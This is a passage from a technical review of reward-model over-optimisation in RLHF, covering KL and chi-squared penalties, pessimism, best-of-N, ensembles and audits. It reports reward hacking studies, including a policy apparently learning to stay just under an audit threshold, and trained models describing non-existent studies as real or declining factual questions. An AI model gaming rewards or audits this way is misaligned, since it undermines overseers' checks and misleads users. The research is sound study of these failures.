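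That figure, roughly 10 nats per token, suggests which errors a KL limit can prevent. At the same rate, a policy that 1% of the time produced the 2,048-token gibberish that Zhang and colleagues found would have a KL divergence of about 200 nats, for a gain of less than half a point. A KL penalty therefore discourages gibberish, but it is a much weaker defence against errors in plausible text. If π_ref opens 5% of its answers with flattery and the reward model scores flattery highly, a policy can open every answer with flattery at a KL divergence of about 3 nats.

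Heavy tails do not make disaster certain, because the theorem proves only that bad policies exist near π_ref, not that training finds them. Developers can also remove the heavy tails by capping the reward, but the cap can introduce an error of its own. Kwa and colleagues point out that a trading agent with capped rewards would have no reason to care about very large gains or losses.

### Why χ² controls what KL doesn't

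The χ² divergence is another measure of distance from π_ref:

χ²(π) = E_ref[(π/π_ref − 1)²] = C(π) − 1.

Because e averages zero under π_ref, we can subtract 1 from the ratio in the derivation of the coverage bound without changing the error in π's value. The bound then tightens slightly to

E_π[e] ≤ ε·√χ²(π).

This bound uses ε in place of the σ in the KL bound, so it holds for any error with finite variance, including the one in the heavy-tail table. For the three policies in that table, K falls towards zero while χ² rises from about 100,000 to 10 million to 1 billion.

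If a response has probability 0.0001 under π_ref, a policy with a KL divergence of at most 1 nat from π_ref can give it up to 15.5% of the time, but a policy with a χ² divergence of at most 1 can give it only up to 1% of the time.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue on these grounds that KL penalties are too weak and that developers should penalise χ². We can derive the benefit in two steps. Since ε√χ² is at most τχ² + ε²/(4τ) for any τ > 0,

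Ĵ(π) − τ·χ²(π) ≤ J(π) + ε²/(4τ).

The penalised score can't overstate any policy's true value by more than a fixed amount, however far the policy has moved. If π̂ maximises that score, then for any comparison policy π*

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 2τ·χ²(π*) + ε²/(2τ),

which equals 2ε√χ²(π*) at the best choice of τ. The coverage of the policy that the search selects has disappeared from the bound, and only the coverage of the comparison policy remains. The same steps for a KL penalty give 2σ√(2K(π*)), so the weakness of KL lies in its dependence on σ.

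Under a KL penalty, π/π_ref grows exponentially with the learned reward, whereas under a χ² penalty it grows linearly and, with rewards between 0 and R, can't exceed 1 + R/(2τ). For R = 1 and τ = 0.1, that limit is 6, compared with 22,026 under the KL penalty. At τ = 0.05, the KL-penalised policy gives the earlier bad response 69% of the time, and the χ²-penalised policy gives it 0.06% of the time. But an excellent response with the same learned reward and the same rarity would also stay at 0.06%, because the policy's probabilities depend only on the learned reward and π_ref.

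A pure χ² penalty can push some probabilities to exactly zero, so Huang and colleagues combine it with KL, which lets them implement it as a one-line change to DPO. They prove a regret bound that depends on the comparison policy's coverage. In *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) extend the theory to online learning, where new comparisons arrive during training. For a broad family of penalties that includes this mixture, their cumulative penalised regret over T rounds grows only as log T, with a constant that depends on the penalty.

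### Coverage collapse

A KL penalty towards π_ref can also fail when the reward is perfectly accurate. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) study REINFORCE, the gradient method on which PPO builds, with the true reward and exact gradients, so all three errors are zero. Even then, the policy can almost stop giving the best responses while its average reward rises.

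In a small example, responses A, B and C have rewards 1, 0.9 and 0, and the policy gives them 10%, 80% and 10% of the time, so its value is 0.82. In the simplest parameterisation, with one weight per response, the gradient for each weight is the response's probability times its advantage (its reward minus the value), which is 0.018 for A, 0.064 for B and −0.082 for C. B's weight increases more than A's because B is more common, even though A has the higher reward. After one step at a learning rate of 0.2, the value has risen to 0.822, but the probability of A has fallen from 10% to 9.95%.

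Huang and colleagues construct a problem with one prompt in which this goes much further. The starting model gives a best response at least one time in six. Before training reaches a regret of ε, the probability of a best response becomes exponentially small in 1/√ε, even though the average reward never falls. The gradient then almost vanishes, so REINFORCE needs exponentially many steps to recover. Best-of-N, which keeps sampling from the starting model, would find a best response within a handful of draws.

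Adding a KL penalty doesn't help in this construction. A regret as small as ε is possible only if the penalty weight is also of order ε, and a penalty that weak doesn't start to pull the policy back until the policy has already over-optimised the learned reward.

Their remedy is to reset the reference policy. Training starts with a strong penalty towards π_ref, which permits only a modest improvement. The improved policy then becomes the new reference, and the process repeats. If each round finds its exact optimum, the policy after t rounds is proportional to π_ref·exp(t·r/τ), and its probability of giving a best response never falls. Under the same condition, its regret is at most τ·log(C₀)/t, where C₀ is the average number of draws from the starting model needed to get a best response. With C₀ = 6, τ = 1 and 100 rounds, regret is at most 0.018. Approximate optimisation suffices if each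 round is accurate enough. Huang and colleagues prove complete guarantees for policies that are linear in fixed features before normalisation. DeepSeek's published training procedures also reset the reference.

With a learned reward, however, resets gradually remove the penalty's protection. The formula for t rounds is the same as for a single round with penalty weight τ/t, so the limit on π/π_ref rises from exp(R/τ) to exp(t·R/τ). With τ = 0.5, the policy gives the earlier bad response, which had probability 0.0001, 0.03% of the time after one round and 69% after ten, although the penalty was equally strong in every round.

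## Can regret be bounded without uniform convergence?

Regret can be bounded without uniform convergence because it depends on the learned value's error at only two policies, the best policy π* and the selected policy π̂. The error at π̂ is harder to control because nobody knows in advance which policy a search will select. Pessimism removes the error at π̂ from the bound by changing what the search maximises.

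### Maximising a lower bound

Suppose that L(π) is a number we can compute from the data, that it never exceeds the true value J(π), and that π̂ is the policy with the highest L. Then

Because L is a lower bound on J and π̂ maximises L, J(π̂) ≥ L(π̂) ≥ L(π*). The regret J(π*) − J(π̂) is therefore at most J(π*) − L(π*).

π̂ does not appear on the right-hand side. If L(π) is the learned value minus a margin b(π), and the learned value of every policy π is within b(π) of its true value, then regret is at most 2b(π*).

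Suppose policy A has an estimated value of 0.68 with a margin of 0.05, and policy B, whose responses are rare in the data, has an estimated value of 0.9 with a margin of 0.6. Plain maximisation selects B, whose true value may be as low as 0.3. Pessimism compares the lower bounds, 0.63 and 0.3, and selects A. If B is the better policy, pessimism still selects A, and the bound allows a regret of up to 1.2.

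The lower bound has to hold at π̂, which depends on the data, so proofs usually make it hold for every policy at once. This is a uniform statement, but a much weaker one than uniform convergence, because the lower bound for a poorly covered policy can be −1,000 at every sample size without affecting the guarantee. Newey and McFadden's one-sided condition also allows this, since underestimating a bad option does no harm.

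### Pessimism for a linear reward

For a linear reward, Zhu and colleagues start from the set of all weights within a distance f of the fitted weights η̂. They measure distance as in their convergence result, so the set contains the true weights with probability at least 1 − δ if f is C·√((d + log(1/δ))/n). (When the comparisons leave some direction undetermined, they add a small extra term.) The lower bound for a policy is its lowest value under any weights in the set:

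L(π) = η̂·(φ_π − v) − f·κ(π).

Here φ_π is the average feature vector of the policy's responses, and v is a baseline feature vector, which the formula needs because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. The coverage term κ(π) is the most that the reward gap between π and the baseline can change when the weights move by a distance of 1. By the three-line argument, regret is at most

2C·κ(π*)·√((d + log(1/δ))/n).

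The regret bound depends on coverage only through the best policy's coverage. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on the order κ·√(d/n) across all problems with a given level of coverage.

In their four-response problem, plain maximum likelihood selects a₁ whenever a₂ wins its only comparison with a₃. With n = 10,000, a radius f of 0.05, and a₃ as the baseline, the coverage term is about 1 for a₄ and 100 for a₁, because the reward of a₁ relative to a₃ depends on that single comparison. The lower bound is 1.46 − 5 = −3.54 for a₁ and 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05 for a₄, so pessimism selects a₄, the best response.

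The choice of baseline matters a great deal. Zhu and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, using the most common feature vector in the data. In their example that is a₂, which appears in every comparison. Relative to a₂, the data show that a₁ is slightly better and leave a₃ and a₄ very uncertain, so pessimism selects a₁ and loses 1 point of true reward. Plain maximum likelihood selects a₁ only 27% of the time. The theorem still holds with this baseline, but κ(π*) is 100, which makes the bound useless.

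These lower bounds all follow from one event, that the set contains the true weights, so they hold for all policies at once, and the policy class can be as large as we like. The proof still needs uniformity, but over reward models instead of policies, because the log-likelihood must be sufficiently curved at every allowed weight vector.

Methods without a reward model can't do this. Wan and colleagues learn from recorded outcomes, and their lower bounds must hold uniformly over the policy class, so the class's complexity appears in their regret bound. Even so, they need overlap only for the best policy. Where the recorded data never include a policy's choice, one of their estimators substitutes the worst possible outcome. If outcomes lie between 0 and 1, and a policy averages 0.9 in the 70% of cases with usable data, its estimated value is 0.63 before subtracting any margin.

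### Pessimism for other reward families

For a neural reward model, the set of plausible weights has no convenient shape, and Zhu and colleagues note that their algorithm may not be directly implementable. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) avoids constructing the set. For each policy, its algorithm considers the reward model that makes the policy look worst relative to a baseline policy, with a penalty on reward models that fit the comparisons badly. It selects the policy that does best in this penalised worst case.

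Their regret bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n and requires good coverage only of the policy we want to compete with. It also contains the square root of the logarithm of the reward family's covering number, so it still relies on the covering argument from Newey's proof, now applied to the rewards. The family must contain the true reward. The constants are large and include a factor of (1 + e^R)² for rewards between 0 and R, which is about 14 for R = 1 and 22,000 for R = 5. At R = 5, guaranteeing a regret of at most 0.1 would take tens of billions of comparisons even for a very small family.

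Under some conditions on the reward family, the adversarial problem reduces to ordinary DPO plus a term that rewards imitating the baseline policy. In an example with three possible responses, the data contain one comparison, in which A beats B. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of B's probability to A's, so a policy that gives A half the time and an untested response C the other half fits the data perfectly. If the baseline is the set of preferred responses, the extra term raises the probability of A itself and leaves none for C. The extra term improved on plain DPO in experiments with two 7-billion-parameter chat models, but those experiments don't test the size of the bound.

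### Why best-of-N degrades

Best-of-N can return a given response only if that response is among the N draws from π_ref, so it is at most N times as likely as π_ref to produce that response. Its coverage coefficient is therefore at most N. By the coverage bound, the learned reward can overstate the value of best-of-N by at most √(N·ε²), where ε is the learned reward's root-mean-square error under π_ref.

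In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang and colleagues combine this with the chance that the draws contain no good response. For rewards between 0 and 1, leaving out constants and logarithms, regret is at most

C(π*)/N + √(N·ε²).

With C(π*) = 10 and ε = 0.01, both terms are 0.1 at N = 100. At N = 10,000, the first term falls to 0.001, but the second rises to 1. The best N is about (C(π*)/ε)^(2/3), which developers can't compute without knowing both C(π*) and ε. It may also differ between prompts.

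Best-of-N can fall short of the best possible regret even when N is chosen perfectly. Huang and colleagues prove that for every N there is a problem with good coverage on which best-of-N has regret of order ε^(2/3), up to logarithms, while the best possible order is ε. Reducing ε tenfold therefore improves the guarantee for best-of-N by a factor of 4.6 instead of 10. Best-of-N matches the optimal rate if no response is much more likely under π* than under π_ref, which is a stricter condition than requiring the ratio of the two probabilities to be small on average.

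With a larger N, the search finds better responses, but the only limit on how far it moves from π_ref also becomes weaker.

### InferenceTimePessimism

The algorithm that Huang and colleagues propose separates these jobs. N sets the computing budget, and a second number β sets the degree of caution. For each prompt, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw N responses from π_ref and score them with r̂.
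2. Find the threshold λ at which the average of max(0, (r̂ − λ)/β) over these responses is 1. This quantity is each response's weight.
3. Draw new responses from π_ref one at a time. Accept each with probability equal to its weight divided by the largest possible weight, and return the first one accepted.
4. If the algorithm accepts none of N responses, return one further draw.

Suppose that five equally common responses score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and β is 0.2. The threshold is 0.467, and the weights are 0, 0, 0.67, 1.67 and 2.67, which average 1. The algorithm returns the top response 53% of the time, the second 33% and the third 13%. Best-of-N would almost always return the top one for large N.

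The result approximates the best policy under a χ² penalty, and increasing N improves the approximation without changing that policy. With β = 0.1, InferenceTimePessimism returns the earlier bad response, which had probability 0.0001, about 0.06% of the time however large N becomes, whereas best-of-N almost always returns it once N is large enough. InferenceTimePessimism also needs N to be only somewhat larger than 1/β, while simulating a KL-penalised policy in this way can take about exp(1/β) draws.

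Up to constants, regret is at most

√(C(π*)·ε²) + β·C(π*) + ε²/β.

Setting β to ε/√C(π*) makes all three terms equal, and the resulting bound matches the coverage lower bound up to a constant. Performance can still fall as N grows if it starts above the level the resulting bound guarantees, but it can't fall below that level. Choosing the best β again requires knowing ε and C(π*).

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with four reward models of increasing size. They fixed N at 8,192 and used the best β for each case. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to single answers from the starting model.

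| Starting model and method | OASST (1.4B) | Gemma-RM (2B) | Llama-RM (3B) | ArmoRM (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, best-of-N | −5.6 | +4.1 | +12.1 | +13.1 |
| Phi-3-Mini, pessimism | +0.9 | +5.6 | +12.0 | +12.4 |
| Mistral-7B, best-of-N | −12.1 | +22.5 | +58.3 | +63.7 |
| Mistral-7B, pessimism | +4.2 | +25.4 | +57.3 | +53.2 |

Pessimism prevented the loss of accuracy that best-of-N caused with the weakest reward model, but it lowered Mistral's accuracy by about 10 points with the strongest. The comparison favours pessimism because the researchers tuned β but not N, and they report that best-of-N performs similarly with a well-chosen N. Many differences across their tasks were not statistically significant. They suspect the reason is right-or-wrong scoring, which makes the average and maximum probability ratios equal for a policy that gives every correct answer equally often. Theory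 predicts that best-of-N does well when these ratios are equal.

### Algorithmic stability

Pessimism deals with errors in the reward model but not with the prompt-sampling error, which algorithmic stability can bound without considering every policy in the class. A training algorithm is uniformly stable with constant s if replacing one of its m training prompts changes the resulting policy's score on any prompt by at most s.

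Stability bounds the prompt-sampling error because training prompts and fresh prompts come from the same population. Suppose we replace a training prompt x with a fresh prompt x′ and retrain. The new policy's score on x has the same distribution as the original policy's score on x′. The two policies' training sets differ by only one prompt, so their expected scores on x differ by at most s. On average, then, the sample reward objective overstates the trained policy's learned value by at most s. The policy that answers its training prompts perfectly and all others terribly does not meet the stability condition, because removing a prompt from the training set changes the score on that prompt from 1 to 0.

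*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* applies this to KL-penalised training with a linear reward and policies of the exponential form. It proves that regret on the penalised objective is of order 1/√m, up to logarithms. The main assumption, feature coverage, is that every feature vector, including those for new prompts, is a combination of the directions in which features vary across responses to the same training prompt, plus a small remainder. The remainder can be no longer than about 1/m.

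The number of features doesn't appear in the bound, but the bound's constant depends on how unevenly the features vary. If the variance is 1 in the most variable direction and 0.01 in the least variable direction that the training prompts cover, one factor in the constant is 1/0.01² = 10,000, and m has to be well above that before the bound is informative. Training by gradient ascent for T steps adds a term of order T^(−1/4), which falls to 0.01 after about 100 million steps, ignoring constants.

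The theorem assumes that the algorithm receives true rewards. The same weights, those of the true reward, are then optimal for every prompt, so the training prompts contain no misleading signal for the policy to fit. If we substitute a learned linear reward, the same proof shows that training approaches the best policy for that reward. The theorem therefore bounds the prompt-sampling error but not the reward-estimation error or the limit error.

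### Fresh comparisons

Developers can also collect new data from the policy they have trained. If the new comparisons come from π̂ itself, its coverage coefficient relative to them is 1, so the coverage assumption holds for the current policy. For example, if the policy always gives the same bad response, the new data will consist of that response. If a reward model has a root-mean-square error of ε on the new responses, its estimate of π̂'s value is off by at most ε.

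After refitting, however, the search selects another policy, and the problem can return. If 50 unrelated bad responses all score higher than the best response, a loop that searches fully in each round may need 50 rounds to correct them. An underrated response may go uncorrected, because the policy rarely gives it and new comparisons rarely include it. Zhu and colleagues suggest comparing the pairs whose reward difference the existing data determine least precisely. In the four-response problem, that rule would immediately select more comparisons involving the first feature.

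Fresh human ratings can also check a finished policy without a uniform convergence argument, because the policy is fixed before the ratings arrive. By Hoeffding's inequality, 1,000 independent ratings between 0 and 1 estimate its true value to within 0.043 with 95% confidence. Checking 20 saved checkpoints the same way widens the margin only to 0.058, so choosing the best-rated one loses at most 0.116 relative to the best of the 20. This bound does not cover better policies that the search never visited.

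### Audits during training

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, tested audits during reinforcement learning. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on a learned reward and used the average of two 8-billion-parameter reward models as the "gold" reward, g. For audited responses, they replaced the learned reward with g. If the learned reward exceeded g by an amount s greater than a tolerance t, they also subtracted a penalty of F·(s − t).

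They kept the expected fine constant by setting the audit probability p times F to 1. Under that rule, the policy's expected payment for a response is

g + (1 − p)·s if s is at most t, and g + t − p·s if s is larger.

The payment can't exceed g by more than (1 − p)·t, however badly the learned reward overrates the response. This follows from the audit rule, though the paper doesn't draw the conclusion. Subtracting that constant from the payment gives a valid lower bound on the gold reward, so audits with these fines are a form of pessimism. The audits correct limit error as well as estimation error, but only relative to the gold reward, which is itself a learned model.

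Two other language models judged how often the trained policy's answers beat the starting model's.

| Audit | Probability | Fine F | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 0.666 |
| Random | 2% | 50 | 0.672 |
| Random | 5% | 20 | 0.708 |
| Random | 20% | 5 | 0.714 |
| Random, no fine | 5% | 0 | 0.680 |
| Targeted | 5% planned | 20 | 0.731 |

Each tenfold increase in the audit probability p raised the win rate by 3.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 6.5. The expected payment barely depends on p when p is small, so a perfect search should have done about equally well at 2% and 5%. But rare fines have to be large, so a few heavily fined responses dominate each training step. Auditing with 2% probability reduced the share of the learned reward's gain that didn't appear in the gold reward from 41% to 20%, but the judges saw almost no improvement in the answers.

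Targeted audits checked responses that the main reward model scored much higher than a second one did. They had the highest win rate, but as the policy changed they came to cover 8.2% of responses, and they were no more effective per audit than random ones. The policy may also have learned to stay just under the threshold. Scores were 3.7% more common there than expected, compared with 0.1% under random audits, although the interval for the difference included zero.

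### When the lower bound is wrong

The strongest practical objection to pessimism is that it may be impossible to compute a valid lower bound L on a policy's value when the reward model is a large neural network. If L exceeds the true value of the chosen policy π̂, the excess is added to the regret bound. Maximising L tends to select policies for which L is too high, just as maximising the learned reward tends to select policies whose reward is overestimated.

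A common substitute for a confidence set is an ensemble, in which developers train several reward models and lower a response's score when the models' scores for it differ. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pre-trained five language models from different random seeds and fine-tuned each five times, giving 25 reward models per task and model size. On ordinary test data, the 25 models' accuracies had a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But on two of the tasks, when two reward models with different pre-training seeds scored the same 16 responses, they gave their highest scores to different responses more than half the time.

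Ensembles of five reward models did better than single models, and did best when the members had different pre-training seeds. But over-optimisation continued wherever all the members made the same mistake. For example, summarisers became too brief when trained for factual accuracy and too wordy when trained for summary quality, and assistants overused formulaic answer formats.

In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) explain why disagreement does not reveal such mistakes. Suppose each member's error is the sum of a shared part and an independent individual part. Averaging J members divides the variance of the individual part by J but leaves the shared part unchanged, and disagreement depends only on the individual part. For example, if the standard deviation is 0.5 for the shared part and 0.1 for each individual part, five members typically disagree by about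 0.09. Subtracting twice this disagreement lowers a score by 0.18, but the ensemble overrates the highest-scoring of 10,000 equally good responses by about 1.9.

Disagreement can also be high when the average is fairly accurate. If the members share no error and their individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, they disagree by about 0.45, but the average is typically off by only 0.22. Afrin and Shihab also cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving, in which an ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its error.

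In the audit experiments, Wang and colleagues also trained a policy on the lower of the scores from two reward models with different pre-training. Its win rate was 0.614, below the 0.666 for ordinary training. They ran this condition with only two random seeds, but the result shows that a more conservative score doesn't necessarily lead to better answers.

No analysis of the ensemble's scores alone can detect a shared error. If every member overrates a response by 1 point, the scores are the same as if the response were 1 point better and every member were right. Afrin and Shihab conclude that developers need an outside measure of quality or further assumptions. A single stronger judge isn't enough, because noise in its ratings looks like an error shared by the whole ensemble. With two outside measures whose errors are independent of each other and of the ensemble's, that noise cancels on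 average, and developers can estimate the shared error's variance. Two closely related language models are unlikely to meet this condition, so Afrin and Shihab suggest combining different kinds of measure, such as an exact verifier and a separate judge.

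## Do measured over-optimisation curves behave as the theory says?

Measured curves broadly agree with the theory. True reward rises roughly like √K at first, and more comparisons raise its peak. The curves give little support to the idea that the number of weights in a network determines the loss.

The three errors should respond differently when developers change the number of comparisons n, the distance K from the reference policy, or the size of the policy network.

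| What grows | Reward-estimation error | Limit error | Prompt-sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons n | Falls, like 1/√n in the classical case | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| Distance K | Can grow like √K | Can grow like √K | Can grow, because more policies are in reach |
| Policy weights, at a fixed K | Same bound | Same bound | Covering bound grows like the square root of their number |

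The √K entries assume sub-Gaussian errors. Best-of-N has no prompt-sampling error, so the last column matters only for reinforcement learning.

### A reward model in place of people

Plotting true reward during a search takes too many human judgements to be practical. Gao and colleagues introduced the workaround that most later studies use, which is to treat a large "gold" reward model as the truth. Their gold model, InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. They kept 10% of the pairs for testing and fitted smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to the rest. They then searched against each smaller model with best-of-N or PPO. Every response also had a gold score, so they could plot true reward against K.

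Two formulas fitted the gold scores well:

- best-of-N: α·√K − β·K
- reinforcement learning: √K·(α − β·log √K)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and its data. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula from results up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000. They picked the reinforcement-learning formula by trial and error. Its slope is infinite at K = 0, so it can't be right near that point.

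Both formulas imply that the gain rises to a peak and then falls. It returns to zero at four times the peak's K for best-of-N, and at about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning. If the best-of-N peak came at N = 400, the gain would vanish only at about N = 1.3 billion.

The early rise has the same shape as the σ√(2K) limit on true gain given in the section on KL penalties. If true rewards are σ-sub-Gaussian, the later fall can't follow the best-of-N formula indefinitely as K grows, because the formula eventually drops in proportion to K and no policy can lose more than σ√(2K). Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from responses unlike those in the training data, which is the coverage problem.

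### Data, reward-model size and policy size

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models learned almost nothing. Above that, more data raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation, though α and β didn't follow a simple formula in n. New comparisons lowered the test loss much more than repeated passes over the same ones. Random guessing gives a test loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave 0.686, four passes over the same 2,000 gave 0.684, and one pass over 8,000 gave 0.655.

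Larger reward models gave higher gold scores and over-optimised less, which is the opposite of what you would expect from their parameter counts. With 90,000 comparisons, the smallest model had about 33 parameters per comparison and the largest about 33,000, so a √(d/n) bound with d equal to the number of parameters would be much worse for the largest. The 2,000-comparison threshold also hardly changed with model size, although Gao and colleagues mention that other internal results disagreed. The likely explanation is that a larger pre-trained network comes closer to the gold model, which reduces limit error, and that fitting it uses far fewer parameters than it has.

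Gao and colleagues compared policies of two sizes, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started out better and gained less, but the gold score peaked at almost the same K for both, and the gap between learned and gold reward was almost the same. Having five times as many weights would make the covering bound about 2.2 times as large, but the measured gap showed no comparable increase.

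This is only tentative evidence against the view that dimension drives the loss, because, as *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) points out, there were only two sizes. The gap between the two scores also compares them on the same responses, so it mostly leaves out prompt-sampling error, the only one of the three errors that the policy's covering number bounds. The peak in the gold score is more relevant.

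Later evidence on policy size is mixed:

- *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) held a 32-billion-parameter reward model fixed and increased the policy from 9 to 200 billion parameters. The average gain from training fell from 4.4% to 1.9%. That fits Gao and colleagues' finding that larger policies gain less, but a smaller gain isn't the same as more over-optimisation.
- *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* cites a comparison in which a 6.9-billion-parameter model over-optimised less than a 1-billion-parameter one when trained directly on preferences. It also cites work outside language models in which more capable agents often reached higher learned reward and lower true reward.
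- Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained story-writing policies on the verdicts of language-model judges. With a judge that reasoned before answering, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked near step 130, the 4-billion one near step 320, and two smaller ones near the end of training. With a judge that answered immediately, larger policies simply did better. Each curve is a single run, and steps aren't a measure of distance, so the larger policies may just have moved faster.

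### KL is an imperfect yardstick

Gao and colleagues used no KL penalty in most of their reinforcement-learning runs. When they added one, the gold score at any given K stayed the same, so the penalty worked like stopping early. But the learned reward at a given K rose, which increased score inflation. They warn that this result may depend heavily on training settings.

Reinforcement learning also needed much more KL than best-of-N for the same gain. This is compatible with the theory, since σ√(2K) is only an upper limit and a policy can change in ways that affect neither reward. But developers can infer little about a safe K for one search method from a safe K for another. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against learned reward rather than against KL, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

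### How much true reward can n comparisons buy?

Gao and colleagues found no formula for the effect of data, but Aouad and colleagues propose that the attainable gain in true reward is of order √min(log n, K).

They derive it from a deliberately simple model. There is a large stock of possible responses, whose true rewards are independent normal draws with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of them admissible. Someone chooses n pairs to compare without knowing the rewards, and a policy then picks an admissible response using the results. The reference policy knows nothing about rewards, so its expected reward is μ. For any policy within K nats of it,

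gain ≤ σ·√(2·min(K, log(1 + 2pn))).

The K part is the entropy inequality from the section on KL penalties, applied to the true reward instead of the error.

The part with n rests on counting. n comparisons involve at most 2n different responses. A response that never appears in a comparison has expected reward μ whatever the data show, because rewards are independent, so choosing it gains nothing on average. The gain therefore can't exceed the expected value of Z, which is the largest excess over μ among the admissible responses that someone compared (or zero, if that is larger). On average there are at most 2pn such responses. For any t > 0, Jensen's inequality and the formula for a normal variable give

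exp(t·E[Z]) ≤ E[exp(t·Z)] ≤ 1 + 2pn·exp(t²σ²/2) ≤ (1 + 2pn)·exp(t²σ²/2).

Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives E[Z] ≤ log(1 + 2pn)/t + tσ²/2, and minimising the right-hand side over t gives E[Z] ≤ σ·√(2·log(1 + 2pn)).

Suppose σ = 1, p = 1% and K = 4. Distance alone limits the gain to 2.83. With 600 comparisons the data limit is lower, at 2.26, so moving further from the reference policy can't raise the limit on the gain. With 300,000 comparisons the data limit is 4.17, so distance is the constraint and more comparisons won't help unless K rises too.

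Aouad and colleagues give a method whose gain is within a factor of √2 of the bound when both the data and the KL budget are large. It takes about √(2n) responses (774 when n is 300,000), compares every pair, and chooses the highest-ranked admissible response within the budget. If the labels are noisy and follow the Bradley–Terry model, ranking responses by their share of wins works almost as well. The practical advice is to let K grow in proportion to log n.

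In this construction, however, the learned reward is the expected true reward given the data, so its average equals the true average for every policy that uses only those data. Score inflation is therefore zero, and the average true reward levels off as K increases but never falls. The theorem limits how much a search can gain, but it doesn't explain why further search lowers the true reward in practice.

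The independence assumption is as doubtful here as in Marklund and colleagues' theorem, because real reward models generalise from one response to another. The fraction p crudely approximates this generalisation by letting prompts share responses.

### Fitting the formula

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and fitted Qwen3 reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The training data came from 1,000 real user prompts, with 300 pairs of responses to each. They increased n from 600 to 300,000 comparisons by adding prompts, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered all 1,000. The curve therefore mixes the effect of more comparisons with the effect of more varied prompts.

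They tested each reward model on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses per prompt, which allows best-of-N up to about 8 nats, and recorded the highest gold score at any N. They then fitted a + b·f(n) to ten of these peaks for four choices of f. The table gives the share of variation each fit explained (R²) for the smallest reward model with noiseless labels.

| Function of n | R² |
|---|---|
| √log n | 0.992 |
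| log n | 0.990 |
| √n | 0.803 |
| n | 0.571 |

Growth is clearly much slower than √n. The first two rows differ only slightly, and the difference is not statistically significant. This is expected because, between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √log n plotted against log n deviates from a straight line by at most about 4% of its total rise.

√log n and log n are a little easier to tell apart with the larger reward models. With noiseless labels, √log n fitted significantly better than log n for both models, though its R² fell to 0.972 for the largest under best-of-N. With Bradley–Terry noise, which changed 33.6% of the labels, log n fitted the smallest model slightly better (R² of 0.954 against 0.951). Replacing best-of-N with an approximation to the optimal KL-penalised policy made little difference.

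The formula also fitted even though it assumes normally distributed rewards, and gold scores were skewed towards low values in the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues inspected. But each fit has a free intercept and slope, so it tests the shape of the curve and not the constants in the theorem. The fits also don't test the advice about K, because they concern the height of the peak.

### Slow gains and fast-shrinking errors

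The √log n growth in attainable gain is compatible with the classical theory, where error shrinks like √(d/n), because the two rates measure different things. The classical rate bounds how far a policy may be from the best one available, while √log n describes how good the best choice can be. Multiplying the data by 100 should therefore cut the error tenfold but barely raise the attainable gain.

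In the logistic-regression example of Sur and Candès, going from five comparisons per feature to ten more than halved regret, from 16% of the best attainable reward to 7%. The same change raised the policy's gain by only about a tenth, from 84% to 93%.

If the policy class and its best policy are fixed, gain equals a constant minus regret, and at a classical rate it would level off like a − b/√n. In Aouad and colleagues' model, the maximum gain keeps rising because more comparisons bring in more responses, and the best response in a larger set is slightly better.

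The a − b/√n curve isn't among the four that Aouad and colleagues report, but it would have completed 79% of its rise between 600 and 300,000 comparisons by 10,000, while the √log n curve would have completed about 50%. Since √log n fits the data so closely, the measured gain was probably much nearer 50%, and reward models were still improving steadily at sample sizes where a small, fixed statistical model would have levelled off. This doesn't contradict the √(d/n) bound, which is only an upper limit on the error, and nobody knows what d should be for a fine-tuned network.

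### Reinforcement learning with both scores on view

Best-of-N and related methods don't change any weights, so the formula also needs checking against training that does. In the runs without audits, Wang and colleagues trained policies with 1 to 2 billion parameters for 600 steps and tracked both the learned reward and the average of two gold models. Learned reward kept rising, but gold reward levelled off instead of falling. In one run the gold score peaked at step 370, then stayed flat. The share of the learned reward's gain that didn't appear in the gold reward rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600. By the end, that share averaged 41% to 66% across four combinations of policy and reward model.

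These policies had moved 112 to 261 nats from their starting points, far beyond what best-of-N can reach. Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the KL penalty. In one run with a weaker penalty, gold reward fell slightly, which is consistent with the idea that a penalty works like early stopping.

Some behaviours changed greatly despite the plateau. One reward model gave higher scores to confident detail, and policies trained on it described non-existent studies, laws and towns as if they were real in 97% to 100% of tests, up from 83% and 95% before training. Another gave higher scores to the appearance of diligence, and policies trained on it did not answer factual questions in 67% and 98% of cases, up from 10% and 21%. They typically explained how to look up the answer instead.

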